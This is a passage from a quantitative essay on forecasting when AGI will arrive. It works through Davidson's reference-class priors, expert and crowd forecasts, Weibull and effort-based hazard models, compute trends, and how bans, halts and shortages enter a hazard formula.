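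These adjustments are reasonable, but they weaken the check, because if a forecaster changes the inputs whenever the output looks absurd, the output can never be evidence against the method. Davidson says that he sometimes uses his view of a reasonable final probability to constrain the inputs.

### From four classes to one range

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Davidson's weight |
|---|---|---|
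| Ambitious technologies a field is trying to build | Above 1/3000, with estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 | Most |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Some |
| Technologies under development in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Little |
| Mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

Davidson informally combines these into a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 and prefers the higher end. He also avoids much higher values because they make past failure count too strongly as evidence that AGI is impossible. If a forecaster starts with a first-trial probability of 1/10 and a 20% chance that AGI is impossible, 64 years of failure raise the chance that it is impossible to 67%, which he finds implausible.

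His best guess of 1/300, "perhaps higher", is the same as his conservative estimate from the class of ambitious technologies, so the other classes mostly limit the range. That estimate rests on his judgement that a 25% chance in the first century feels about right, which I think is the weakest part of the argument. He himself calls all his arguments for the number fairly weak, and thinks one could reasonably differ from his figures by a factor of three or more in either direction.

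The academic reviewers suggested other classes. One was very hard ancient ambitions, such as immortality, teleportation, predicting the future, controlling minds, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the Moon. Only the flight to the Moon has succeeded. If we give each of these six ambitions 2,000 years of effort, the rate is one success in 12,000 years, far below Davidson's lower bound. But hardly anybody was working on a Moon flight for most of that time, so counting every year equally makes the same mistake as counting AI research from the Bronze Age. Another suggestion was to use the time between the idea of a technology and its realisation. For computers, this was about a century, from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing, which suggests a rate of about 1/100.

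Davidson thinks using a few imperfect classes is better than using none. He chose his four because he could get usable constraints from them, not because they were the most relevant.

The reviewer who liked the conjectures also objected to turning all this into one probability, because a single figure does not distinguish a coin we know to be fair from one we know nothing about. He preferred to keep several probabilities, each with its own weight. He also suspected that ten clever people would soon think of relevant factors that the report had missed. Davidson accepted both points, and noted that averaging into a single figure is fine for someone who wants to maximise expected value, but not for someone who follows a more cautious rule.

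### Reading a rate out of expert forecasts

A forecaster can avoid reference classes by taking a rate from an existing forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs surveys and forecasting tournaments, published a suitable forecast in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The median expert on its panel gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If AGI does arrive before then, the median expert expected it by 2050.

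If half of the panel's 80% probability falls by 2050, the probability of AGI by then is 40%. The cumulative hazard is −ln(0.6), or 0.51, which is 2.1% a year over the 24 years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2050. Continuing at the same rate to the end of 2099 gives a probability of 79%, almost exactly the panel's 80%, so one constant rate reproduces both answers.

The other 20% covers AGI arriving after 2099 or never. If we treat all of it as the chance of "never" and apply a constant hazard with a median of 2050 to the remaining 80%, we get only a 70% chance of AGI before 2100, which contradicts the panel's 80%.

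A problem with the 40% is that multiplying two medians does not generally give the median of the products. The table shows three imaginary experts whose medians match the real panel's.

| Expert | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% | 57% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| C | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 20% |

The median probability of AGI by 2050 is 20%, half of what the multiplication gives, and the implied rate is 0.9% a year. If we reassign the answers in the middle column so that A says 50%, B 60% and C 20%, the median rises to 47.5% and the rate to 2.7%. The right method is to calculate each expert's probability first and then take the median. Without the individual answers, 2.1% is only a rough guide.

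A rate of 2.1% is also much higher than any rate derived from the reference classes. A first-trial probability of 1/300 in 1956 falls to 1/370, or 0.27% a year, by the end of 2026. Even the optimistic 1/50 falls to 0.83%. Part of the gap may come from the definition of AGI, although the panel's definition was demanding and required AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Most of the gap probably comes from evidence that Davidson deliberately left out, especially the performance of current AI systems.

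The experts already know about that evidence, and about the 70 years without AGI. A forecaster who treats their 2.1% as a first-trial probability for 1956 and then updates on those years counts the failures twice and gets about 0.85%. A forecaster can make the same mistake with reasons to expect earlier or later arrival. If the panel already expected heavy investment in AI, raising its rate because of that investment counts it twice.

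### When the median date recedes

On the forecasting website Metaculus, members of the public predict when the first "weakly general" AI will exist. To qualify, a single system must pass four tests, including a conversation test and the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. This is a much easier milestone than AGI as Davidson defines it. In August 2025 the median forecast was April 2027, 20 months away. In July 2026 it was August 2028, 25 months away.

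The crowd's median date moved 16 months later over 11 months. Under a constant hazard, the median date moves a month later for every month without success, which accounts for 11 of the 16 months. Only the other five reflect greater pessimism, and they correspond to a fall in the implied rate from 42% to 33% a year.

Even this fall need not reflect bad news, since failures alone lower the estimate of an uncertain rate. Eleven months without success lengthen the median wait by about four and a half months with two virtual successes, which is close to the observed change, and by the full 11 months with one. The crowd therefore behaved much like a forecaster who started with two virtual successes and learned only that the milestone had not arrived, though its members also read the news, and some may have joined or left in between.

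The crowd may never have had a constant hazard in mind. Most members may have expected success in a narrow window around April 2027, for instance because they thought the remaining work would take a known amount of time. If so, eleven quiet months should have barely moved the date, and a delay of 16 months would mean they had learned something discouraging.

A forecaster can't tell from the median alone which reading is right, but the rest of the distribution can help. Under a constant hazard, the date by which success is 75% likely is twice as far away as the median. For the July 2026 forecast, that date would be September 2030, 50 months away. If the crowd's actual 75% date is much earlier, the constant rate is a poor summary of its views, and the forecaster shouldn't carry the 33% forward.

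### How wording changes the rate

A stated forecast also depends on how the question is phrased. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2017) reports a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers about when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans. Respondents asked when the chance of this would reach 50% gave a median of 40 years, but those asked for the probability that it would happen within 40 years gave a median of 30%.

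These answers should have matched, but they convert to constant hazards of 1.7% and 0.9% a year. Asking for a year instead of a probability produced earlier forecasts and nearly doubled the rate.

The description of the milestone had an even larger effect. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at all tasks within 45 years, but thought it would take about 120 years to reach a 50% chance that machines could do all human jobs. The implied rates are 1.5% and 0.6% a year. A job is made up of tasks, so it is hard to see how both answers could be right.

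The calculation from the 2026 panel combines both forms of question, since the 80% is a probability and 2050 is a year. If wording affected that panel as much as it affected the researchers in 2016, asking directly for the conditional probability by 2050 might have produced 30% instead of 50%. The overall probability by 2050 would then be 24%, and the rate 1.1% a year. Nobody knows whether the effect is that large for this panel, but a survey could measure it by asking half of the experts one form of the question and half the other.

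### Writing the justification down

A written justification should let another forecaster disagree with a particular number for a particular reason. For each parameter, it should give the value's source, the range that source supports, and the evidence that would change the value. The justifications for two of the rates in this section might look like this.

| Parameter | Source | Range | Evidence that would change it |
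|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability of AGI: 1/300 a year, from 1956 | Eleven successful research efforts with a median of 75 years, and a threefold cut for missing failures | 1/1000 to 1/100 | A count of research goals that includes the failures |
| Hazard rate of AGI: 2.1% a year, from the end of 2026 | Expert panel of 2026, from two medians multiplied together | At least 0.9% to 2.7% | The experts' individual answers, or a direct question about 2050 |

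The source entry should include the definition of the milestone and the date from which the rate applies, because a rate borrowed without them may have been estimated for a different milestone or period. It should also list the evidence the source already took into account, so that nobody counts it twice. A forecaster who chose the rate by intuition should record that too.

For the last column, it helps to decide in advance how far the evidence would move the first-trial probability. Davidson suggests collecting goals that were as central to their fields as AGI is to AI research, and counting how many the fields achieved. Under the conversion formula, the probability would fall to about 1/900 if one in ten succeeded within a century, and rise to about 1/150 if four in ten did.

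## When the hazard depends on time and research effort

The estimates so far used the same true chance of AGI in every year, which is often wrong. Engineers with ten years of known construction work ahead of them will not finish next year, and their chance of finishing rises as the remaining work shrinks. The amount of effort changes too, and a field gets more work done in a year with 20,000 researchers than with 200. A forecaster can let the hazard rate depend on time, or can count effort instead of years.

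### Hazards that rise or fall with time

The usual model for a changing hazard is the Weibull distribution, whose cumulative hazard after t years is

H(t) = (t/s)^k

Here s sets the time scale and k sets the shape. The hazard rate is the slope of H:

h(t) = (k/s) × (t/s)^(k−1)

With k = 1 the hazard is constant. With k = 2 it rises in proportion to time, with k = 4 it rises with the cube of time, and with k below 1 it falls.

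At the median, H equals ln 2, or 0.693. If the median is 20 years, then H(t) = 0.693 × (t/20)^k. At ten years, H is 0.693 divided by 2^k, which is 0.347 for k = 1, 0.173 for k = 2 and 0.043 for k = 4.

| k | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 30 years | In years 11–20, if the first ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 50% | 57% | 18% |
| 1 | 29% | 50% | 65% | 29% |
| 2 | 16% | 50% | 79% | 41% |
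| 4 | 4% | 50% | 97% | 48% |

Two forecasters with the same 20-year median can thus give probabilities of success within ten years that differ sevenfold. If that decade passes without success, the chance for the next decade stays at 29% with k = 1 but rises from 4% to 48% with k = 4, because the forecaster with k = 4 expected no success in the first decade.

A forecaster can find k from two stated probabilities by converting each to a cumulative hazard and dividing ln(H₂/H₁) by ln(t₂/t₁). Probabilities of 10% within ten years and 50% within twenty give a k of 2.7. The two medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel give a k of 1.03, which is close enough to 1 that one constant rate reproduced both.

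When k is not 1, the forecast depends on the date when the clock starts. With k = 4 and a 20-year median, the chance of success in the first year is about 1 in 230,000. A forecaster who restarts the clock every January and keeps the median 20 years away will give success that same tiny chance every year.

A rising Weibull hazard also has no ceiling. With k = 4, a forecaster would give a 68% chance of success in the year after 40 years of failure. Davidson rejects the normal distribution for the same reason, because nobody should be growing more confident of success each year after 500 years of failed effort. A k of 4 doesn't suit a problem that might turn out to be extremely hard, though it can suit a construction project with a known amount of work left, as long as the forecaster abandons that value once the work overruns badly.

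### Counting effort instead of years

A Weibull model with a rising hazard uses elapsed time as a proxy for accumulated work. Davidson also tries counting the work directly in his researcher-year model, where a trial is a 1% increase in the total years that AI researchers have worked so far.

Write R(t) for that total. If every small percentage rise in R brings the same chance of success, the chance during a short interval dt is θ × dR/R, where the constant θ is larger for easier tasks. Dividing by dt gives the hazard rate:

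h(t) = θ × R′(t)/R(t)

The fraction R′/R is the growth rate of R, so the yearly hazard is proportional to how fast the total is growing. Adding up to a deadline T gives

H = θ × ln(R(T)/R(0))

Doubling the total research effort adds the same amount to the cumulative hazard H whether it takes five years or fifty. If the number of researchers has always grown at a steady rate, total effort grows at that rate too, and the hazard per year is constant. A model with a constant hazard per calendar year is therefore a special case of this one.

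### Why percentages and not absolute amounts

Under this definition, one extra researcher-year counts for as much in a field that has done 100 as a hundred extra do in a field that has done 10,000. Davidson derives the rule from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. The level of technology, A, rises at the rate

A′ = δ × L × A^φ

where L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ describes how past progress affects present work. A positive φ means that earlier discoveries make researchers more productive, and a negative one means that ideas are getting harder to find. During the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology kept growing at a roughly steady rate. If φ were 1 or more, the extra researchers should have made growth accelerate, so Jones takes φ to be below 1. Solving the equation then gives

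A ∝ R^(1/(1−φ))

so a 1% rise in R always raises A by the same percentage. If φ is 0.5, for example, that percentage is about 2%. Davidson then assumes that every 1% rise in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, and the rule for R follows.

The evidence about φ supports only the first half of the derivation. The assumption about A is a judgement, which Davidson defends as a way to express uncertainty that spans several orders of magnitude. He also argues that the alternative, treating each researcher-year as one trial, gives implausible results. If the field grows 11% a year and the prior has one virtual success, each new year adds 11% to all the trials so far. The yearly chance therefore climbs to 1 − 1/1.11, or about 10%, and stays there even after a thousand years of failure. The same model also concentrates the probability in a narrow band of years, which is hard to justify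 without knowing how difficult the task is.

One weakness of percentage trials is that a field that doubles its total research effort in one year gets the same credit as one that doubles it over ten, although some research can't be hurried. Davidson also points out that a field may be growing quickly because its earlier work went well, and his model doesn't use that evidence.

### From a chance per year to a chance per unit of effort

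The reference classes give a chance per year, which Davidson converts into a chance per trial of research effort. He assumes that a typical research field grows 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of US researchers from 1930 to 2014. He then sets the chance per trial so that a field growing at that rate gets the same forecast whether he counts years or effort.

A year of 4.3% growth contains ln 1.043 / ln 1.01, or 4.23, rises of 1%. A first-trial probability of 1/300 a year, with its 299 virtual failures, therefore becomes about 1/1,270 per trial, with 1,265 virtual failures. Davidson estimates that AI research has grown faster than a typical field, at 11% a year, which makes 10.5 trials a year. That is 671 failures from 1956 to the end of 2020, with 168 more trials to come by the end of 2036. The probability of AGI by then is

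168 / (1,265 + 671 + 168) = 8.0%

Counting effort instead of calendar years multiplies the trials by 2.5 but only doubles the 4% probability, because it multiplies the past failures as well. Some individual fields grew as fast as 8.6% a year, and using that rate as typical instead of 4.3% lowers the result to 5.1%.

### Counting computation

Davidson's third kind of trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation (compute) that anyone has used to develop a single AI system. He measures it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. He would have preferred to use the total compute of all AI research, but the compute used in the largest training run is easier to track.

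To convert the chance per trial again, he needs to know how many doublings of compute are equivalent to one doubling of research. As a guide, he uses an OpenAI study of ImageNet, an image-recognition test. Over seven years, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 44, or 5.5 doublings, while total researcher-years roughly doubled. He therefore prefers to treat five doublings of compute as equivalent to one doubling of research.

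It is easiest to count the trials in factors of ten. From $1 of computing in 1956 to the language model GPT-3 in 2020, which took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP and $4.6 million, the record rose by 17.7 factors of ten. The virtual failures for 1/300 convert to another 27.3. If the record rises by m more factors of ten before the deadline, the probability of AGI is

P = m / (27.3 + 17.7 + m)

Davidson assumes that the price of compute falls a hundredfold by 2036, and that the largest run then costs either $100 million or $100 billion. The $100 million run gives m = 3.3 and P = 7%, and the $100 billion run gives m = 6.3 and P = 12%.

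His central result for compute is higher because he averages this method with three others:

- The lifetime method gives AGI a 50% chance by the time the largest run reaches 10^24 FLOP, his estimate of what a human brain performs in 30 years.
- The evolutionary method gives it a 50% chance by 10^41 FLOP, an estimate for all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history, and ignores failures below 10^21.
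- The log-uniform method spreads 80% of the probability evenly over the factors of ten between 10^21 and 10^41.

The last two give the highest figures, largely because they start counting so late that few failures had occurred by 2020. Davidson's results for AGI by the end of 2036 are:

| Trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% |

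The columns use first-trial probabilities of 1/1000, 1/300 and 1/100 a year, but other inputs also differ between them. The low researcher figure is based on 7% growth and the high one on 16%, while the low compute figure is based on $100 million of spending and the high one on $100 billion. The spread between columns therefore overstates the effect of the first-trial probability. With the first-trial probability fixed at 1/300, increasing researcher growth from 3% to 21% a year raises the result from 3.2% to 11%.

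### The 2021 assumptions against the record

Davidson had no direct count of AI researchers, so he based his 11% on the growth in peer-reviewed AI papers. The AI Index, an annual report, put that growth at 11.4% a year over the two decades before its 2019 edition. Attendance at the largest conferences grew faster, by 21% a year from 2011 to 2018, while publications in OECD data grew only 3% a year in the decade to 2019.

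The uncertainty matters less than this range suggests. If researcher numbers grew 11% a year until the end of 2020 and 21% a year afterwards, the result would rise from 8% to just under 12%. If growth instead fell to 3%, the result would be 5.5%. Total researcher-years respond slowly to a change in hiring because they include all the work done before 2020.

Spending on the largest training run has already passed the $100 million that Davidson called a conservative assumption for 2036. Davidson's final forecast, which combines the three kinds of trial, assumes the largest run will cost $1 billion by 2036. The largest run Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and cost $490 million by Epoch AI's estimate. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, probably cost about the same. Middle values from Epoch AI's ranges for its chips, training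 time and hourly price give roughly $400 million to $500 million.

Training runs will probably exceed the $1 billion figure nearly as soon. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and projected runs above $1 billion by 2027. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives a slower 1.9-fold growth for the hardware cost of leading machines, partly because hardware cost excludes staff and the increasing length of training runs. Even at that rate, a cost of $490 million would double in a little over a year.

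No known run has cost more than $1 billion yet. A chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, with data to July 2026, shows the most expensive run in the hundreds of millions. But developers rarely publish these costs, and they can afford more. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026.

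The trials are increases in compute rather than dollars, and the gap between Davidson's assumptions and actual growth is wider for compute. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the record for training compute rose about 1,700-fold, or 3.2 factors of ten, in five years. Davidson's $100 million case allowed 3.3 factors of ten over sixteen years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth of training compute at fivefold a year, or 4.2 factors of ten from the end of 2020 to the end of 2026. Davidson's $1 billion case reaches 4.3 factors of ten in 2036.

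The formula for P shows how this changes the forecast. The last column assumes that AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026. Its first three rows also assume that compute rises evenly.

| Path of the largest training run | Factors of ten, 2021–2036 | AGI in 2021–2036, as of the end of 2020 | AGI in 2027–2036, as of the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million by 2036 | 3.3 | 6.9% | 4.3% |
| $1 billion by 2036 | 4.3 | 8.8% | 5.5% |
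| $100 billion by 2036 | 6.3 | 12% | 7.7% |
| Fivefold a year to 2026, then 2.5-fold | 8.2 | 15% | 7.5% |
| Fivefold a year throughout | 11.2 | 20% | 12% |

The last row is hard to believe because, if costs kept growing 2.4-fold a year alongside the compute, a single run would cost about $12 trillion by the end of 2036. There are also reasons to expect growth to slow sooner. Part of it has come from longer training runs, which Epoch AI expects to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. The leading laboratories have also been taking a rising share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI argues that once they can't raise that share further, their compute can grow only about as fast as chip production. The 2.5-fold rate in the fourth row is the current yearly growth in the computing power of AI chips sold.

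On that path, the corrected inputs raise the $1 billion case from 8.8% to 15%. Applying the same path to all four of Davidson's compute methods raises his central estimate from 15% to about 24%. He would have reached these higher figures at the end of 2020 with better forecasts of compute.

The correction is smaller for someone forecasting at the end of 2026. Davidson's spending assumptions would then give an average of about 10% for the remaining ten years, and the new path gives about 13%. The gap is smaller because much of the unexpected growth has already happened without producing AGI, and those trials now count as failures. Grok 4, for example, used 500 times the compute at which the lifetime method gave AGI a 50% chance. In the log-uniform method, however, failure raises the chance of AGI for each remaining factor of ten in compute from 4.4% to 5.5%, because that method assumes AGI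 will probably arrive before 10^41 FLOP.

### What happens when growth slows

The number of researchers can't keep growing forever. According to a note in the edition of Davidson's report on Open Philanthropy's website, growth of 12.9% a year until 2100 would result in 360 million AI researchers, about 5% of today's world population.

When the number of researchers levels off, each year's work adds a smaller percentage to the total research done. A field that has been growing 11% a year has done about ten years' worth of work at its current size. If growth stops, the total rises by a fraction of roughly 1/(10 + t) a year after t years, so the hazard halves in ten years and falls by three-quarters in thirty. If AI research had stopped growing at the end of 2020, Davidson's 8% estimate for 2036 would have been 4.7%.

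Over very long periods the effect is very large. Davidson considers a case where the number of researchers grows 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stays level. The probability that AGI still hasn't arrived after 1.2 million years is 41%, compared with about 0.025% if the trials are calendar years.

The forecast changes much more abruptly when trials are measured in compute. If growth in the largest run's compute slows from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year at the end of 2026, the chance of AGI in the next year drops at once from 1.4% to 0.8%. If that growth stops, the chance drops to zero, because only a run that beats the record counts as a trial.

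That zero is an artefact of the definition. Researchers would go on improving algorithms, and Davidson's exchange rate rests on evidence that these improvements are worth a lot of compute. As future work, he suggests a trial that combines research and compute, so that the hazard depends on a weighted sum of their growth rates. At his exchange rate of five to one, 11% growth in research counts for about a third as much as fivefold growth in compute. If compute then stopped growing while research kept growing at the same rate, the hazard would fall by three-quarters.

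## Entering inciting and blocking considerations

A base hazard reflects what a forecaster expects before considering particular events, such as a ban on large training runs or a shortage of chips. To include such an event, the forecaster has to decide which of five parts of the formula it changes. Choosing the wrong part can distort the forecast as much as misjudging the size of the effect.

### Five places in the formula

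In the table, h is the base hazard and T is the number of years to the deadline. The last column applies each change separately to a hazard of 3% a year over the 16 years from January 2027. Without any change, that hazard gives a probability of 38.1%.

| Claim | Place | Probability by the deadline | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| After s years, work goes m times as fast | Multiplier | 1 − exp(−hs − mh(T − s)) | m = 1.5, s = 3: 49.1% |
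| Nothing can arrive in the first d years | Changed start date | 1 − exp(−h(T − d)) | d = 3: 32.3% |
| With probability c, work stops for L years | Temporary halt | (1 − c)(1 − exp(−hT)) + c(1 − exp(−h(T − L))) | c = 20%, L = 5: 36.1% |
| With probability u, the milestone is impossible | Never share | (1 − u)(1 − exp(−hT)) | u = 10%: 34.3% |
| Another event, with rate b, would end the attempt for good | Competing event | h/(h + b) × (1 − exp(−(h + b)T)) | b = 1% a year: 35.5% |

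A multiplier above 1 represents an inciting consideration, and one below 1 a blocking consideration. Changing the date when the hazard begins can also raise or lower the probability. If a necessary factory opens a year early, so that the hazard is zero for two years instead of three, the probability rises from 32.3% to 34.3%. The start time for counting failures is a separate date, which affects the estimate of the base hazard.

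The formula for a halt averages two forecasts, one with the halt and one without, because forecasters rarely know whether a halt will happen.

The *never share* is the probability that the milestone never arrives. Davidson assigns 10% of his initial weight to AGI being impossible, or 20% in his most pessimistic case. Failures raise the never share. In the table's example, 16 years without success would raise it from 10% to 15%.

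A *competing event* prevents the milestone if it happens first. Suppose the milestone has a constant rate h and the competing event has a constant rate b. The probability that neither has happened by time t is exp(−(h + b)t), and if neither has, the milestone arrives in the next short interval dt with probability h dt. Multiplying these two probabilities and summing from now to the deadline T gives the probability that the milestone arrives by T, which is h/(h + b) × (1 − exp(−(h + b)T)). The fraction h/(h + b) is the probability that the milestone ever arrives, which is 75% when h is 3% and b is 1%.

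The milestone has a 35.5% chance of arriving within 16 years and before the competing event. Multiplying its 38.1% chance without the competing event by the 85.2% chance that the competing event doesn't happen in those 16 years gives only 32.5%. That figure is too low because it leaves out cases where both happen but the milestone comes first, such as the milestone in 2030 and the competing event in 2035.

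### Matching the place to the claim

A ban can enter the model in four of the five places, depending on its terms. If one country bans the work and researchers elsewhere carry on, the ban is a multiplier below 1. A moratorium with an expiry date is a temporary halt. A rule against starting until a regulator is operating changes the start date. A permanent worldwide ban that governments might agree on in a future year is a competing event.

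The never share is for claims about what is already true, such as that physics rules the technology out, so a ban doesn't belong in it. The difference is clearest for early deadlines. A never share lowers the probability for every date by the same proportion, so 10% cuts the chance of arrival within two years from 5.8% to 5.2%. A competing event, such as a ban, at 1% a year leaves that chance at 5.8% because it has had little time to happen.

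Loose wording can hide whether a consideration slows the work or might block it entirely. Suppose an engineer says that energy limits "could be a 20% setback". If the engineer means that work will go 20% more slowly, the chance of arrival within 16 years falls from 38.1% to 31.9%. If the engineer means a 20% chance that the limits make the milestone impossible, it falls to 30.5%. The two answers are close at 16 years, but over 100 years they become 91% and 76%, because slower work still reaches the milestone eventually. A forecaster with a distant deadline therefore needs to know which meaning the engineer intended.

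### An example to the start of 2043

Suppose a forecaster starts from the 3% hazard and has three further beliefs:

- Better research tools will multiply the hazard by 1.5 from the start of 2030.
- There is a 20% chance that governments will halt all work for five years from the start of 2032.
- There is a 10% chance that the milestone is impossible.

With the tools, three years at 3% add 0.09 to the cumulative hazard and thirteen years at 4.5% add 0.585. The total is H = 0.675, which gives a probability of 49.1%.

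The halt would remove five years at 4.5% a year, or 0.225, leaving H at 0.45 and the probability at 36.2%. Weighting that case at 20% and the case without a halt at 80% gives 46.5%. Multiplying by 0.9 to account for the 10% never share gives 41.9%.

| Step | Cumulative hazard H | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Base hazard of 3% a year | 0.48 | 38.1% |
| Multiplier of 1.5 from 2030 | 0.675 | 49.1% |
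| 20% chance of a halt, 2032–2036 | 0.675 or 0.45 | 46.5% |
| Never share of 10% | 0.675 or 0.45, if possible at all | 41.9% |

The same halt lowers the forecast by 2.6 points here but by only 2.0 points in the base case, because the hazard in each year is now higher. A forecaster who reports the effect of a halt therefore needs to say what else is in the model.

### Headwinds and tailwinds without a hazard rate

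One entry in Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest combined considerations without a model of time. To estimate the probability of AGI by 2043, the entrant started with four existing forecasts, by Joseph Carlsmith, Ajeya Cotra, Holden Karnofsky and Davidson. None gave a figure for 2043, so the entrant assumed that probability grows linearly over time. For example, a forecast of 50% after 18 years became 50% × 21/18 after 21 years.

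The last column of the table uses a constant hazard instead.

| Forecast | Counted from | Weight | Straight line to 2043 | Constant hazard to 2043 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 52% by 2070 | 2022 | 0.4 | 21.9% | 27.5% |
| Cotra, 50% by 2040 | 2022 | 0.2 | 58.3% | 55.5% |
| Karnofsky, 10% by 2036 | 2016 | 0.2 | 13.5% | 13.3% |
| Davidson, adjusted to 5.7% by 2036 | 2020 | 0.2 | 8.2% | 8.1% |
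| Weighted average | | | 24.8% | 26.3% |

For Carlsmith, the constant rate is −ln(0.48)/48, or 1.53% a year. Over 21 years the cumulative hazard H is 0.321, which gives a probability of 27.5%. For Cotra, the rate is ln 2/18, or 3.85% a year, and H is 0.809. The straight line is too low for Carlsmith because 2043 comes before the date of his forecast, and too high for Cotra because 2043 comes after the date of hers. Cotra's line would reach 100% in 2058 if extended.

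The two errors partly cancel, so the baseline changes by less than two percentage points. A constant hazard may not be right either. Cotra also gave 15% by 2030, and a Weibull curve through both her figures gives 60% by 2043.

The entrant also made an error with Carlsmith's forecast. A straight line from 52% gives 22.75%, but the published figure is 21.9%, which is what a forecast of 50% would give. Karnofsky's line starts too early, in 2016, so it includes years that had already passed without AGI. Starting in 2022 at the same rate lowers his figure from 13.5% to 10.5%.

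Next, the entrant listed 18 tailwinds and 10 headwinds, giving each a probability and a weight. The heaviest tailwinds included a 75% chance of a new paradigm in AI, with a weight of 0.6. The heaviest headwind was an 88% chance that companies would go on moving work to countries with cheaper labour, with a weight of 0.7. The entrant combined all 28 into a second estimate of AGI by 2043, with a median of 10.2%, and then averaged it with the baseline:

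0.25 × 24.8% + 0.75 × 10.2% = 13.9%

The published range runs from 7.0% to 20.7%. With the second estimate's low and high values (5.1% and 15.2%), the same formula gives 10.1% and 17.6%. To match the published range, the baseline would also have to vary, from about 12.5% to 37%, but the entrant gives only one baseline.

The bigger problem is that the second estimate probably isn't a probability of AGI. Multiplying each probability by its weight and adding up gives 1.96 for the tailwinds and 1.39 for the headwinds. The entrant's considerations therefore favour AGI on balance, yet including them lowered the forecast from 24.8% to 13.9%. An average of the scenarios that counts headwinds as negative comes to about 9%, so the entrant probably used something similar. Such an average measures the balance of good and bad news, and it would be negative if the list contained only headwinds, which is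 impossible for a probability.

In a hazard model, the baseline probability of 24.8% over 21 years means a cumulative hazard of 0.285. Lowering the probability to 13.9% requires multiplying the hazard by 0.52, and the published range corresponds to multipliers from 0.25 to 0.81. The entrant would have had to argue that the headwinds and tailwinds together roughly halve the chance of AGI in each year, and a critic could then have asked for the reasons.

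### What the base rate already contains

The baseline also creates a risk of counting incentives twice. Carlsmith's 52% is the product of a 65% chance that AGI-like systems will be feasible by 2070 and an 80% chance that people will have strong incentives to build them. The entrant gave this forecast the largest weight partly because it covered incentives. Several of the headwinds then lower the result again for weak incentives.

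To avoid this, a forecaster has to check whether the base rate already includes the consideration, which depends on how the rate was derived. Davidson's calendar-year estimate uses only the passage of time and the absence of AGI, so it doesn't include evidence of unusually fast growth in computing power. His compute-based estimate already includes that growth, so adding a multiplier for it would be a mistake.

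Often a base rate contains part of a consideration, because whoever set it thought the event might happen. Take the help that AI systems give to AI researchers. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), the evaluation group METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. Suppose a forecaster had set the 3% base hazard earlier, while giving a 60% chance that such help would double the hazard. With r as the hazard without help, the base hazard is

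0.6 × 2r + 0.4 × r = 1.6r

If the forecaster becomes certain that the help doubles the hazard, the rate should rise from 1.6r to 2r, a multiplier of 1.25. The 16-year probability then rises from 38% to 45%. Doubling the current 3% rate would give 62%, which is too high because the 3% already includes the expected help. If the help turned out to have no effect, the multiplier would be 1/1.6 and the probability would fall to 26%.

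METR's finding concerns one company, and a faster pace of improvement may not raise the chance of AGI by the same factor. Justifying a multiplier near 2 for the whole field would require evidence from other laboratories.

The date of the base rate matters too. The expert panel that gave a rate of 2.1% a year for AGI published its forecast in June 2026. Its members could already have accounted for AI help with research, but they could not have known about the training pauses that AI companies announced from August onwards.

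### Shortages and their common cause

Memory chips were in short supply throughout 2026. Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* reports that the shortage should last at least until new factories open in 2028, while the manufacturer SK Hynix expects it to continue through 2030. A shortage slows work without stopping it, so it belongs in the model as a multiplier.

Research on computing power supports this choice. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) study the length of software task that AI agents can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. In their model, if computing power grows half as fast, this length takes twice as long to double. Using OpenAI's spending projections, they estimate that agents will handle month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029.

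In the model, computing power is the only limit on better algorithms. The three authors note that this rules out a takeoff driven by software alone, so their delays would be too long if AI systems could replace scarce computing power with better ideas. They tested part of the model on two families of language models and found the results consistent with it, though not decisive.

Two industry figures give a rough multiplier for the memory shortage. Hindustan Times cites a forecast that capacity for DRAM, the main type of memory, will grow 50% from 2026 to 2028, or about 22% a year. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* reports a Samsung executive's estimate that high-bandwidth memory, the kind of DRAM that AI chips need, will rise from 20% of DRAM production in 2026 to nearly 30% in 2027. Together, these figures imply that the supply of high-bandwidth memory will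 grow about 1.8-fold in 2027.

The total computing power of AI chips sold has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If each unit of computing power keeps needing the same amount of memory, and the hazard is proportional to the growth rate of computing power, the multiplier is ln 1.8/ln 2.5, or about two-thirds. Applying it to 2027 and 2028 lowers the 16-year probability from 38.1% to 36.9%. If the shortage lasts through 2030, the probability is 35.6%. Better chip designs could reduce the effect, and a base rate estimated from 2026 data would already include some of it.

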